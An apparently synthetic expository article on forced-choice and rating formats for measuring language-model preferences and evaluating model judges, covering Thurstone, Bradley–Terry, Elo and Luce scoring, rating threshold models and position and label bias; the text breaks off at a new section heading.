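# Forced-Choice and Rating Formats for Measuring AI Preferences and Capabilities

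## What forced-choice and rating questions ask of a model

Forced-choice and rating questions are the two basic formats for measuring what a language model prefers, what it can do, and how it judges the quality of other answers. A language model is an AI system that produces text in reply to text, so researchers can question it much as pollsters or examiners question people. A forced-choice question requires the respondent to pick one of the listed alternatives. If there are two alternatives, it is called a pairwise comparison. A rating is a score for a single item on a fixed scale, such as 1 to 7. Psychologists developed both formats for human respondents around 1930. Researchers now use them to compare and train language models, and to study whether the models have anything like stable preferences.

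### One pair of tasks, two questions

Suppose a researcher wants to know which of two tasks a model would rather do, (A) finding the bug in a sorting program or (B) writing a product description for a kettle. The researcher asks for one letter, and the model answers "A". In a separate session, the researcher asks the model to rate each task from 1 ("would much rather avoid") to 7 ("would very much like to do"). The model gives debugging a 6 and the product description a 5.

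The answer "A" only ranks debugging above the other task. The model may like both tasks or dislike both, and the gap between them may be large or trivial. Two ratings on a seven-point scale have 49 possible combinations. Debugging scores higher in 21 of them, and the tasks tie in another 7, where a model with no way to decline might still answer "A". That answer is therefore compatible with 28 combinations, including a 7 for debugging with a 1 for the other task, and a 2 for both.

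The two ratings show how highly the model rates each option and how far apart the options are, if the researcher knows how this model uses the scale. If a model rarely goes below 5, a one-point gap may reflect a strong preference, but if it spreads its answers from 1 to 7, the same gap may be noise. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes two persistent weaknesses of ratings: raters differ in how they map quality onto numbers, and small differences are hard to detect when a rater sees one item at a time and has nothing to compare it with. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) lists others, including the framing of the question and social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good.

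Pairwise comparisons avoid the problem of the scale because they don't use one. However, choices over several pairs can be circular. For example, a model might choose debugging over the kettle, the kettle over a translation, and the translation over debugging. Ratings can't be circular, because any set of numbers has an order. This makes them easier to analyze, but it also hides circular preferences when a respondent really has them.

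The researcher also has to decide what counts as the model's answer. They can read the text the model writes, or look at the probabilities it assigns to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) and take the most likely letter. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) reviews work in which these two methods often disagree, especially for models that follow instructions poorly. For models with no training in following instructions, researchers usually compare the likelihood of each option's full wording instead. For ratings, Tripathi and colleagues weight each point on a seven-point scale by its probability, so a model with 60% on "6" and 40% on "5" gets 5.6. This allows finer distinctions than whole numbers do.

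### Where the two formats come from

The theory of pairwise comparison goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), which dealt with specimens such as lifted weights, shades of grey, handwriting samples and children's drawings. An observer who compares the same pair twice does not always give the same verdict, and Thurstone used this inconsistency to measure the distance between the two specimens, which a single choice does not reveal. If an observer picks the first specimen over the second 95 times in 100, the two are far apart; if 55 times in 100, they are close together. Repeated choices do not determine the zero point of the scale, so Thurstone arbitrarily assigned it to one of the specimens. His law also applied only where observers could not answer "equal". Looking back in *The Measurement of Value*, he described the unit of measurement as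 "frankly subjective" but stressed that the method has formal checks of internal consistency.

A language model can fit this scheme badly because the scheme needs a respondent whose answers vary. If a model picks debugging 100 times out of 100, the frequency is the same whether the preference is strong or slight, so a researcher can't calculate a distance from it. Rewording the question or changing the order of the options can create variation, but the frequencies then reflect how stable the preference is across these changes, which may or may not be the same as its strength.

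The social psychologist Rensis Likert introduced the best-known rating format in 1932. Strictly, a Likert scale combines the answers to a set of related items, usually eight or more, so that the quirks of any one item matter less. Most writers now use the name for any single question with graded answers, and much of the work on language models does the same.

Researchers then applied both formats to language models with few changes. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) reviewed fourteen instruments for measuring the values or cultural leanings of models and found that five simply administer human questionnaires. In a prompt from *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025), for example, the model reads a short description of a person and must return one of six exact phrases, from "Very much like me" to "Not like me at all", and no other word. Comparisons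 came into use mainly through training and evaluation. Tripathi and colleagues report that Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues used human preferences to train reward models, which predict how much people will like an answer. They also report that Zheng and colleagues used pairwise preferences to evaluate language models, while Ye and colleagues used scores for single answers. Researchers did not always adopt the statistical theory along with the question format. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures*, for instance, takes its forced-choice design from the tradition that Thurstone began but fits none of that tradition's models to the answers.

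### The formats in between

Several formats fall between a simple choice and a single number. The table lists the formats in order, from those that only compare items to those that present one item by itself. The examples use the two tasks, or four where two are too few.

| Format | The question | What the answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way choice | Debugging or the kettle? | The order of the pair |
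| Choice with a neutral option | Debugging, the kettle, or no preference? | The order of the pair, or the absence of one |
| Multiple choice | Which of these four tasks? | The top item, with no order among the other three |
| Ranking | In what order would you put these four tasks? | A full order without distances |
| Graded comparison | Debugging or the kettle, and by a little or a lot? | The order and a rough distance |
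| Single rating | Debugging, from 1 to 7? | A level, subject to the respondent's use of the scale |
| Rubric score | How many points does debugging earn on each of these criteria? | A level, on criteria that the researcher wrote |
| Yes/no | Would you take on the debugging task? | The side of a threshold on which the task falls |

A neutral option can change the result completely. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models choose one of two alternatives or answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". On questions about stated preferences, the share of neutral answers ranged from 48.2% for the most decisive model to 100% for the least. A plain two-way choice would have recorded all of those answers as preferences. A neutral option also has drawbacks, however. The study had to leave neutral answers out of its rankings because so many ties would have made a full order impossible. Neutral answers are also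 easy to give, and a model whose training rewarded caution may answer "Depends" by default, even where its behaviour shows a clear preference.

Graded comparison is meant to keep the direct contrast between two items while also giving some indication of how far apart the respondent places them. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) uses it for personality statements, and pairs statements of similar desirability so that neither choice makes the respondent look better.

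Forced-choice and rating formats overlap. A rating prompt that accepts only six phrases also makes the model pick from a list, as does a yes/no question. The list contains competing items in a comparison and positions on a scale for one item in a rating. Biases in how a model picks from a list can therefore affect ratings too. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* accounts for this by running each questionnaire twice, once with the answers ordered from high to low and once from low to high.

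### Respondent, test-taker and judge

A model is a respondent when the researcher asks about its own preferences, values or traits, as in the two-task question. According to *Task Preferences*, a third-party summary of a report by the AI company Anthropic, the company used pairwise comparisons over 3,600 synthetic tasks to study the preferences of its model Claude Mythos Preview. These questions have no answer key. Didenko and colleagues designed their instrument so that both options in each scenario are legitimate courses of action, and a model's score is the proportion of its answers that fall on one side.

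A model is a test-taker when the question has a right answer and the researcher wants to know whether the model can find it. It is a judge when it evaluates answers that other models or people wrote. People can also judge answers using the same forced-choice and rating formats.

Forcing a choice does little harm in an exam, because one option is correct and the examiner knows that a model guessing among four options will score 25% on average. But when a question asks for a preference and the respondent has none, its guess is recorded as a preference, and there is no answer key to show that it was a guess. The weakness of multiple choice in capability tests is instead that a model may recognise an answer, or reach it by elimination, when it could not have produced that answer unaided.

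Ratings have little use within a capability test itself, because a model that rates its own arithmetic from 1 to 7 gives an opinion of its skill without demonstrating it. They are more useful afterwards, when someone has to score the model's free-form answers, though the result then depends on the judge.

The right format for a judge depends on how its judgments will be used. A forced choice is enough for a developer choosing between two versions of a model, who only needs to know which one is better. Deciding whether a medical answer is safe to show to patients requires a rating or a yes/no question, because two answers may both be dangerous even if one is better. It also requires some assurance that the judge applies the scale consistently across answers.

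### Reliability, validity and response bias

Reliability is the extent to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. Validity is the extent to which it measures what it is meant to measure. A response bias is a tendency to answer in a certain way regardless of the question's content. A strong enough response bias can make a measurement perfectly reliable but entirely invalid.

If a model always answers "A", it will choose debugging over writing about kettles a hundred times out of a hundred when debugging is listed first. When the researcher lists kettles first, the model appears to prefer writing about them just as firmly. On a four-option exam whose correct answers are spread evenly across the letters, this model scores exactly 25%. As a judge, it always picks the first answer, so a developer whose answers were always shown first would win every comparison. Real models have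 come close to this. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment by Brucks and Toubia in which GPT-4, now an old model, chose the same option position up to 91.67% of the time.

A model that rates everything 6 is just as useless and harder to detect, because changing the order of the items doesn't change its answers. This complicates a finding by Tripathi and colleagues, who gave four open models pairs of answers that followed all formatting instructions equally well and differed only in style. In pairwise comparison, the models declared a tie in 2.4% to 7.3% of cases, although the prompt allowed ties. When they rated the answers singly, the two scores were identical in 84.6% to 93.2% of cases. Ratings did far better on this test, but a model that rated everything 6 would have reached 100%. High agreement on equal answers is therefore evidence of good judgment only if the model also gives different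 scores to unequal ones.

Changing the format alone does not remove response bias. Didenko and colleagues quote the survey methodologist McClendon's warning that forced choice "may substitute one type of response effect for another".

Current models can give very consistent ratings when a question is repeated. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each rated the social desirability of 100 personality statements 30 times. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when every repetition gives identical ratings, was .975 for GPT-5 and .980 for Gemini, and the two models' average ratings correlated at .993. These results are strong evidence of reliability but weaker evidence of validity, because two models that learned from similar text may share the same errors.

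Self-reports show the gap between the two properties even more clearly. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which describes the company's tests of the model, reports that the model's ratings of its own sentiment in automated interviews were among the highest and most consistent of any model it had evaluated. In the same assessment, the concern Opus 5 raised most often was that its self-reports might not be trustworthy, and it often noted that it cannot introspect reliably. That doubt is also a self-report, so it cannot settle whether the ratings are trustworthy. Consistent ratings show that the model has a settled way of answering, but finding out what underlies the answers requires evidence other than self-reports.

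Asking the same question in both formats is a partial check on validity. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas* (2026), GPT-5.4 played 50 characters in 500 scenarios. It first chose among three ways of handling emotion and then, in a parallel run, rated its likelihood of adopting each from 1 to 5. Every statistically significant correlation between a character's traits and its strategies had the same direction in both formats. For example, conscientious characters showed less genuine expression of feeling in both. This agreement makes it unlikely that the forced-choice format created the pattern, but the result comes from a single model, and the check would not detect a bias common to both formats.

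Reliability also depends on whether the researcher uses absolute scores or rankings. Didenko and colleagues gave their two-option scenarios to twenty models, varying the topic and the model's assigned role. For eleven of the models, they also varied the language and the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is. Absolute scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the ranking of the models stayed stable. Such an instrument can therefore show that one model leans further in some direction than another, but not how far either leans. Designers seldom supply the figures needed to tell whether absolute scores are stable, and only three of the fourteen instruments that Didenko and colleagues reviewed came with any reliability statistic.

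## Turning choices and ratings into scores

A scoring model is a formula that links a respondent's answers to a number for each item, based on assumptions about how the respondent arrives at an answer. It returns numbers even when those assumptions are false, so a designer needs to know what they are and which ones can be tested with the data.

### Scores from pairwise choices

In the Thurstone model, each item has a utility, meaning its value to the respondent at the moment of answering. The utility varies around a mean, following a normal distribution, and the respondent picks the item whose utility is higher at that moment. If the utilities of items A and B vary independently,

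P(A over B) = Φ( (μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(σ²(A) + σ²(B)) )

Here μ is an item's mean utility, which serves as its score, σ² is the variance of its utility, and Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. The simplest version gives every item the same variance, so the probability depends only on the gap between the two scores. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead used the forced choices of 23 language models to estimate a separate variance for each of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". A high variance means the outcome sometimes beats much higher-scoring ones and sometimes loses to much lower-scoring ones.

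The Bradley–Terry model replaces the normal curve with a logistic one, which makes the arithmetic simpler:

ln( P(A over B) / P(B over A) ) = λ(A) − λ(B)

The left side is the log-odds of choosing A, and λ is an item's score. If π = e^λ, the equation is equivalent to P(A over B) = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)). Ernst Zermelo devised the model for chess tournaments in the late 1920s, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952.

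Suppose a language model picks debugging over the kettle description 70% of the time. The odds are 70 to 30, or 2.33, and the natural logarithm of 2.33 is 0.85, so debugging scores 0.85 higher. Suppose it also picks the kettle description over a translation 70% of the time. Debugging then scores 1.69 higher than the translation, which corresponds to odds of 5.44 and a win rate of 84.5%. Bradley–Terry therefore predicts an exact win rate for a pair the researcher never asked about. If the true rate were 75%, the scores would still rank the three tasks correctly, but the distances between them would be wrong.

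The equal-variance Thurstone model predicts 85.3% for the same pair. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) note in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that the two models usually give very similar results in practice. Their predictions differ more for lopsided pairs. If both win rates in the example were 95%, Bradley–Terry would predict that the translation beats debugging about once in 360 comparisons, and Thurstone about once in 2,000.

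A single set of scores rarely reproduces every observed win rate exactly, so researchers use maximum likelihood, which finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable. For Bradley–Terry, this means adjusting the scores until each item's expected number of wins equals its actual number. If all pairs appear equally often, the scores rank the items in the same order as their win counts. The model is more useful when some items have faced stronger opponents than others.

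An item that wins every comparison has no finite score, because raising its score always makes the data more probable. This can easily happen with a language model whose answers don't vary. A penalty on large scores keeps them finite, but the gap between that item and the others then depends partly on how strong a penalty the researcher chose. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) includes such a penalty.

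A common way to score neutral answers is to count each one as half a win for both options. Another is to assume that respondents declare no preference when the difference between two options' scores falls within a band around zero, and to estimate the width of that band from the data. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, applies both methods to a survey in which 303 students in Vienna compared six universities for a semester abroad. Between London and Paris, 186 students chose London, 91 chose Paris and 26 had no preference. With ties split, the model gives London a 66% chance of being chosen over Paris. With the band, it gives 61% for London, 28% for Paris and 11% for no preference. Both methods ranked the universities in the same order, but Cattelan warns that results can differ when there are many neutral answers, as there were in *Mind the Gap*.

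### Elo points

The Elo rating, which Arpad Elo designed for chess players, uses the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) / 400))

One unit of log-odds equals about 174 Elo points, so a 70% win rate corresponds to a lead of 147 points, and debugging is 294 points ahead of the translation. A lead of 100 points means a win rate of 64%. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, and leaderboards often centre their scores on an arbitrary number such as 1500.

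Elo is also a method of updating ratings after each game. A player's new rating is the old one plus K × (result − expected result), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how fast ratings move. The final ratings therefore depend on the order of the games. If two language models start at 1500, K is 32, and each beats the other once, the model that wins first ends at 1498.5 and the other at 1501.5. Giving recent games more weight may make sense in chess, where players improve, but a fixed version of a language model does not improve between votes, so the order only adds error. Fitting Bradley–Terry to all the votes at once removes the dependence on order.

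For this reason, a published "Elo score" for a language model may not have been calculated with Elo's updating method. Chatbot Arena is a website that ranks language models by visitors' votes between pairs of answers. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), its first version used Elo, and it later switched to a rescaled Bradley–Terry score.

Scores can rank models accurately but misstate the gaps between them. Kargi and Salinas had eight judge models grade pairs of answers from 1 to 10 on six criteria, recorded which answer scored higher, and fitted Bradley–Terry to the wins. The resulting rankings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.98 with a ranking from human votes, but the scores were off by 27.5 to 63.4 Elo points on average, with strong models too high and weak models too low. Kargi and Salinas attribute this mainly to lost information, because a result of 9 to 8 counts the same as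 8 to 2. When they converted each score difference into a probability of winning and fitted the model to those probabilities, the average error fell to 17.9 points.

### More than two options

For larger sets of options, the psychologist Duncan Luce proposed a rule in 1959 that extends Bradley–Terry. The respondent picks each option with a probability equal to its share of the total worth of the set S:

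P(A from S) = π(A) / (sum of π over all options in S)

In the running example, debugging, the kettle description and the translation have worths in the ratio 49 to 21 to 9, so a respondent who chooses from all three should pick debugging 62% of the time, the kettle 27% and the translation 11%. The odds between debugging and the kettle stay at 7 to 3 when the translation is added. This property is called the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

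IIA is least plausible when two options are near-copies. Suppose the researcher adds a reworded version of the debugging task to the original pair. The worths are now 7, 7 and 3, so Luce's rule lowers the kettle's share from 30% to 18%. A respondent who regards the two debugging tasks as the same would still choose the kettle 30% of the time and split the other 70% between them. *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) uses this difference to test a commercial decision model. The test must present all three options in one question, because this respondent's choices between pairs would fit Bradley–Terry perfectly, with each debugging task chosen over the kettle 70% of the time and over the other debugging task half the time.

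*Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) treats Luce's rule as a Thurstone-type model in which the noise follows a double-exponential distribution, a skewed curve, instead of a normal one. In one interpretation, described by Hamilton and colleagues, a utility tends towards a normal distribution if it is the average of many small impressions, and typically towards a double-exponential one if it is the strongest of those impressions.

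With normal noise, IIA no longer holds exactly, and unequal variances can cause large violations. *Leading the field* (2014) proves that among three or more options with the same mean utility, those with higher variance win more often. Suppose three tasks have the same mean utility, but one task's utility varies widely while the other two hardly vary. Every pair is a 50–50 choice. When all three are offered together, the variable task wins almost half the time, because its utility is usually either well above both others or well below them, and each steady task wins about a quarter of the time. Adding the third task has changed the odds between the variable task and a steady one from 1 to 1 to about 2 to 1.

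### What the scores assume

Preference scores rest on several separate assumptions, which people often group together as "the independence assumption", and testing each one requires different data. The table applies them to the running example, in which A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time.

| Assumption | What it requires in the example | Data that can test it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak stochastic transitivity | A beats C at least 50% of the time | Pairs |
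| Strong stochastic transitivity | A beats C at least 70% of the time | Pairs |
| Bradley–Terry's rule for multiplying odds | A beats C 84.5% of the time | Pairs |
| IIA | Adding C to the list leaves the odds of A to B at 7 to 3 | The same items in sets of different sizes |
| Independent noise between items | A moment when A's utility is unusually high carries no information about B's | Larger sets, and only in part |
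| Independent repeated answers | 100 answers about A and B count as 100 separate pieces of evidence | Repeated pairs, with a record of the wording and session of each |

The requirement on how often A is chosen over C gets stricter with each row. A rate of 75% would rule out Bradley–Terry but satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. At 60%, only weak stochastic transitivity would hold. At 40%, the majority choices would form a cycle, and no single score per item could reproduce them under any of the models above.

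Bradley–Terry and the equal-variance Thurstone model both imply strong stochastic transitivity, but a Thurstone model with item-specific variances does not. Suppose A, B and C have mean utilities of 1, 0 and −0.5, and variances of 0.5, 0.5 and 8.5. A beats B 84% of the time and B beats C 57% of the time, so strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least 84% of the time. A beats C only 69% of the time, because C's utility varies so much that it often exceeds A's. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) places models of this kind in a family that satisfies moderate stochastic transitivity, which requires A's win rate against C to be at least the lower of the other two rates, here 57%.

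This difference affects what a failed test of strong stochastic transitivity shows. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, test language models for this property and present it as common to all random utility models, in which the respondent picks whichever option has the highest noisy utility. They define these models as having noise with the same distribution for every item, so a violation is evidence against Bradley–Terry and the equal-variance Thurstone model. It doesn't refute the model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted, although Chawla and colleagues cite that model as an example of the approach they are testing.

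Independent noise does not guarantee even weak transitivity if its shape differs between items. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, illustrate this with four dice with unusual numbers on their faces. The first die beats the second, the second beats the third, the third beats the fourth, and the fourth beats the first, each two times in three. They also explain why researchers rarely use scoring models that allow such circles. The Bradley–Terry likelihood is log-concave, which guarantees that it has a single peak, so a computer can reliably find the best scores. Makhijani and Ugander prove that parametric models that allow circles lack this property.

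Correlated noise is harder to detect. A prompt that mentions programming, for example, might raise the utilities of debugging and code review together. Thurstone's original law allowed for such correlations, but choices depend only on differences between utilities, which limits what choice data can reveal about the correlations. Cattelan gives an example with three items. In one version, all variances are 1 and the items are uncorrelated. In the other, the variances are 0.75, 1.5 and 1.25, and two of the three pairs are correlated. The difference between any two utilities has a variance of 2 in both versions, so they predict identical choices if the means are also the same. Choices from larger option sets do reveal some correlations, such as the one between an option and its copy.

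Testing IIA fully is impractical because even ten items form 1,013 sets of two or more, and a violation could occur in any of them. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (2020) shows that a test that misses even one kind of violation can fail completely if that kind is present. It suggests testing only the option sets that matter for the application. A researcher who will use only pairs doesn't need IIA to hold for larger sets, unless they report the scores as predictions about choices from those sets.

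Dependence between repeated answers mostly affects how certain the scores look. Suppose a researcher asks a language model to choose between two tasks, using ten wordings ten times each, and the model always gives the same answer to the same wording. If it chooses debugging under seven wordings, debugging's win rate is 70%. Treating the 100 answers as independent gives a standard error of 4.6 percentage points. But there are only ten separate pieces of evidence, so the correct figure is 14.5 points. Researchers can correct for this by treating each wording as one observation when they calculate the uncertainty.

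### Scores from ratings

The usual way to score ratings is to average them. This assumes that the steps on the scale are all the same size, so that moving from 5 to 6 is as much of an improvement as moving from 1 to 2. If the steps differ in size, the average can put items in the wrong order. Suppose a rater gives one answer two 4s and another a 1 and a 6. The first has the higher average, 4 against 3.5. But if the rater reserves 6 for exceptional work, so that it belongs at 8 on an evenly spaced scale, the second answer averages 4.5 and ranks higher. The probability-weighted ratings of Tripathi and colleagues depend on the same assumption.

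Averaging also assumes that all raters use the scale in the same way. A cumulative model drops both assumptions. It places every item on a continuous scale and gives each rater a set of thresholds on that scale, which can be unevenly spaced. A rater awards at least 6 if the item, with some noise, lies above that rater's threshold for 6. In the best-known version, the graded response model,

P(rater r gives item i at least k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ(i) − κ(r,k)))

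where θ is the item's position and κ is the rater's threshold for the rating k. Take an item at position 1. A lenient rater whose threshold for 6 is at 0 gives it a 6 or 7 with a probability of 73%. For a severe rater whose threshold is at 2, the probability is 27%. An average would mix this difference into the item's score, while the cumulative model assigns it to the raters.

Researchers can use separate thresholds for whatever they expect to vary. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* gives each personality statement its own thresholds, since respondents agree with some statements more readily than with others. For graded comparisons, Cattelan describes thresholds that vary between judges, who also differ in how readily they use the extreme answers. When the raters are language models, each model or each version of the rating prompt can have its own thresholds.

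The cumulative model needs raters to score some of the same answers. If one rater sees only the first ten answers and another sees only the next ten, the second rater's low ratings could mean that the rater is severe or that the answers are bad. A seven-point scale also has six thresholds per rater, so each rater must score many items. With less data, a simpler version of the model can use one number per rater to shift all of that rater's thresholds up or down.

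Ratings are easier to combine across studies than choices. As Cattelan points out, researchers can pool ratings from two studies of different drinks, but they can link two sets of pairwise comparisons only if at least one drink appears in both. Pooling ratings still requires that raters in both studies use the scale the same way, or that the studies share enough items to estimate how the raters differ.

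### Yes/no questions and two-way choices

A yes/no question also has a threshold, and signal detection theory shows how much a badly placed threshold reduces accuracy. Engineers and psychologists developed the theory in the 1950s to separate how well an observer can tell two things apart from how willing the observer is to say "yes". Suppose a judge checks answers, half of which are correct, and forms an impression of how correct each one seems. Within each group, correct and wrong, the strength of this impression has a standard deviation of 1, and its average is one unit higher for correct answers. The distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, is the judge's sensitivity, written d′.

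In the yes/no format, the judge accepts an answer if the impression it makes exceeds some criterion. The best criterion lies halfway between the average impressions made by correct and wrong answers. With that criterion, the judge classifies either kind of answer correctly with probability Φ(0.5), or 69%. In a two-way choice between a correct and a wrong answer, the judge picks the one that makes the stronger impression. The difference between the two impressions averages 1 and has a standard deviation of √2, so the judge is right with probability Φ(1/√2), or 76%.

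The same judge scores higher on pairs than on single answers because the question is easier: a pair supplies two impressions to compare and guarantees that exactly one answer is correct. An accuracy of 76% on pairs should therefore count as equal to 69% on single answers. To compare results across the formats, a researcher has to convert both into d′.

A biased criterion lowers yes/no accuracy even though sensitivity stays the same. If the judge is one standard deviation too strict, it accepts 31% of correct answers and rejects 93% of wrong ones, and its overall accuracy falls to 62%. This accuracy makes the judge look less able than it is. The researcher can still recover the sensitivity by recording the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers separately, converting each to a z-score, and subtracting the second from the first. The rates of 31% and 7% convert to −0.5 and −1.5, so the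 sensitivity is 1. Two-way choice avoids this criterion, but a position bias can similarly distort its results.

The comparison assumes that an option is judged the same way alone as it is next to others, which may not hold for language models. If the assumption held, asking about each option separately and taking the one with the highest probability of "yes" should work as well as a direct choice. Rajput and colleagues tried this with their commercial decision model, and the model picked the right option 8.7 percentage points less often than when it chose from the full list. A strict or lenient criterion for saying "yes" cannot explain the gap, since only the order of the probabilities counted. The model's assessment of an option seems to depend on the other options in the list.

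### Trait scores from forced-choice questionnaires

Personality questionnaires score traits from respondents' answers about statements. In a typical forced-choice version, the respondent ranks three statements, each describing a different trait. *A Forced-Choice Neural Cognitive Diagnostic Model of Personality Testing* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the classical scoring method, in which the best-fitting statement earns 3 points for its trait, the next earns 2 and the last earns 1.

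Suppose a questionnaire has ten such blocks measuring conscientiousness, agreeableness and openness. One respondent's true levels of these traits are 7, 6 and 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, and another's are 3, 2 and 1. Both rank the conscientious statement first and the open one last in every block, so both receive 30, 20 and 10 points, even though the first respondent's lowest trait level is higher than the second's highest. Such scores are called ipsative. They show how a respondent's traits rank against each other, but not whether one respondent has more of a trait than another.

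The fixed total also distorts the relations between traits. Every respondent's scores add up to 60, so a higher score on one trait means a lower score on at least one other. If the three scores vary equally across respondents, their average correlation must be −0.5, even when the underlying traits are unrelated.

Thurstonian item response theory tries to avoid this by modelling each choice as a comparison of utilities. The utility of a statement is the respondent's level on its trait multiplied by a loading, which expresses how strongly the statement reflects the trait and is negative for statements that describe a lack of it. In the version that *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* applies to graded comparisons,

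P(answer at least k) = 1 / (1 + e^−(η − κ(k))), with η = (utility of the right statement − utility of the left statement) / √2

Each pair of statements has its own thresholds κ, and higher answers favour the statement on the right. The researcher fits the trait levels, loadings and thresholds at the same time.

Whether this recovers a respondent's absolute levels depends on the statements. Suppose one respondent is 1 unit above average on both conscientiousness and agreeableness, and another is 1 unit below on both. If a pair consists of "I am organised" and "I help others", with equal loadings, the difference in utility is zero for both respondents, so the pair cannot distinguish them. If the second statement is instead "I rarely help others", its loading is negative. With a threshold of zero, the first respondent then has an 80% chance of choosing "I am organised", and the second has a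 20% chance. Statements with unequal loadings also help, though usually less.

The most informative pairs can therefore make it harder to reduce social desirability bias, because one statement often sounds much better than the other. To limit this, that questionnaire's pairs were chosen by an optimisation that first minimised the largest desirability gap within any pair and then balanced positive and negative statements, among other things. Across the 30 pairs, the largest gap was 0.18 points on a nine-point scale.

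The method also needs many respondents, because it estimates loadings and thresholds from the differences between them. The same study had each language model play 50 characters with known personalities. A language model that answers as itself is only one respondent. To score it, a researcher would have to use loadings and thresholds estimated from people or from such characters, and assume that the statements work the same way for the model.

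## Position and label effects, and how to correct for them

The scoring models above assume that an answer depends only on the items themselves, but language models also respond to an item's position in the list (position bias) and to the letter or number attached to it (label bias). Either effect can be larger than the preference or quality difference that the researcher wants to measure. Repeating the question with the items in a different order reveals these biases, but some common corrections distort the scores.

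### Where order and labels enter

In a pairwise comparison, the first option is usually labelled "A". If a model favours that option, it may be responding to the position, the letter or both, and researchers can't tell which if A always comes first. They can separate the two effects by labelling the first option B and the second A in half of the prompts. Multiple-choice questions have the same problem, with more positions and letters.

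The right correction depends on whether the bias comes from an option's position or its label. According to *From Retrieval to Weights*, Zheng and colleagues found in 2024 that the bias in multiple-choice answers came more from the letters than from the order of the options. Comparing the likelihoods of the options' full wordings avoids letters, but it favours phrases that are common in any context. *From Retrieval to Weights* corrects for this by subtracting each option's log-probability after a neutral prompt, which is just the German word for "Answer:". On four-option control questions, where every option appeared equally often in every position, small models scored this way got 70% to 72% right, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer by letter.

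Surveys of models' opinions had a similar problem. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (Won, Jang and Kim, 2026) summarises a 2023 study by Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner that randomised the order of the options in survey questions. The models' answers then spread almost evenly over the options, so much of the apparent difference in opinion between models came from the order of the options. Both findings are about models from 2023 and 2024. The newer measurements below cover pairs and rubrics, so they don't show how strong letter bias still is in four-option exams.

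Ratings can be affected by the order of the score levels and, if a single prompt asks for scores on several criteria, by the order of the criteria.

### Detecting the bias by swapping

To detect position or label bias in a pairwise comparison, the researcher asks about each pair in both orders and records which letter the model chose and which item that letter stood for. Comparing the debugging task with the kettle description this way has four possible results.

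| Answer when debugging is A | Answer when debugging is B | Items chosen | What the answers follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | Debugging twice | The content |
| B | A | Kettle twice | The content |
| A | A | Debugging, then kettle | The letter A or the first place |
| B | B | Kettle, then debugging | The letter B or the second place |

One pair proves little, because a model that answers at random will produce each of these results a quarter of the time. Over many pairs, random answers produce AA about as often as BB, so a clear excess of either is evidence of bias.

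*BayesJudge* (2026) reports such counts for three models that compared summaries of news articles. Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order in 908 comparisons. In 794 of them it chose whichever summary came second both times, and in only one did it choose whichever came first both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a much weaker tendency to choose the second summary. Its verdict depended on the order in 142 comparisons, and it chose whichever summary came second in 68 of them and whichever came first in 38.

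Position bias can change direction with the material, so an estimate from one kind of text may not apply to another. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) had six models compare school reading passages for ease of understanding and student essays for quality, showing every pair in both orders. When GPT-5.4-mini's verdict on two reading passages changed with the order, it had favored the first position 97% of the time. For essays, the figure was 3%.

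Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, measured the net position bias of 21 judges on pairs of chatbot answers. They showed each pair in both orders and calculated how far the share of verdicts for one position differed from 50%. This bias was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 3.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. The last two both had a test–retest reliability of at least 0.95, so repetition alone would not have revealed their bias.

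A judge can have a small net bias even if order often affects its verdicts, because it may favour the first answer on some pairs and the second on others. GPT-5.4-mini had a net bias of only 1.3 points in the test by Norman and colleagues, but Brocai and Becker found that swapping the order changed its verdict on 20% of reading-passage pairs and 27% of essay pairs. Researchers should therefore report how often verdicts change as well as which position benefits.

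When the texts are long, swapping their order can change a model's choice very often. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-5.2 chose the same position in both orders for 46.0% of the pairs in one dataset and 55.6% in another, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

### The order of score levels and criteria in a rubric

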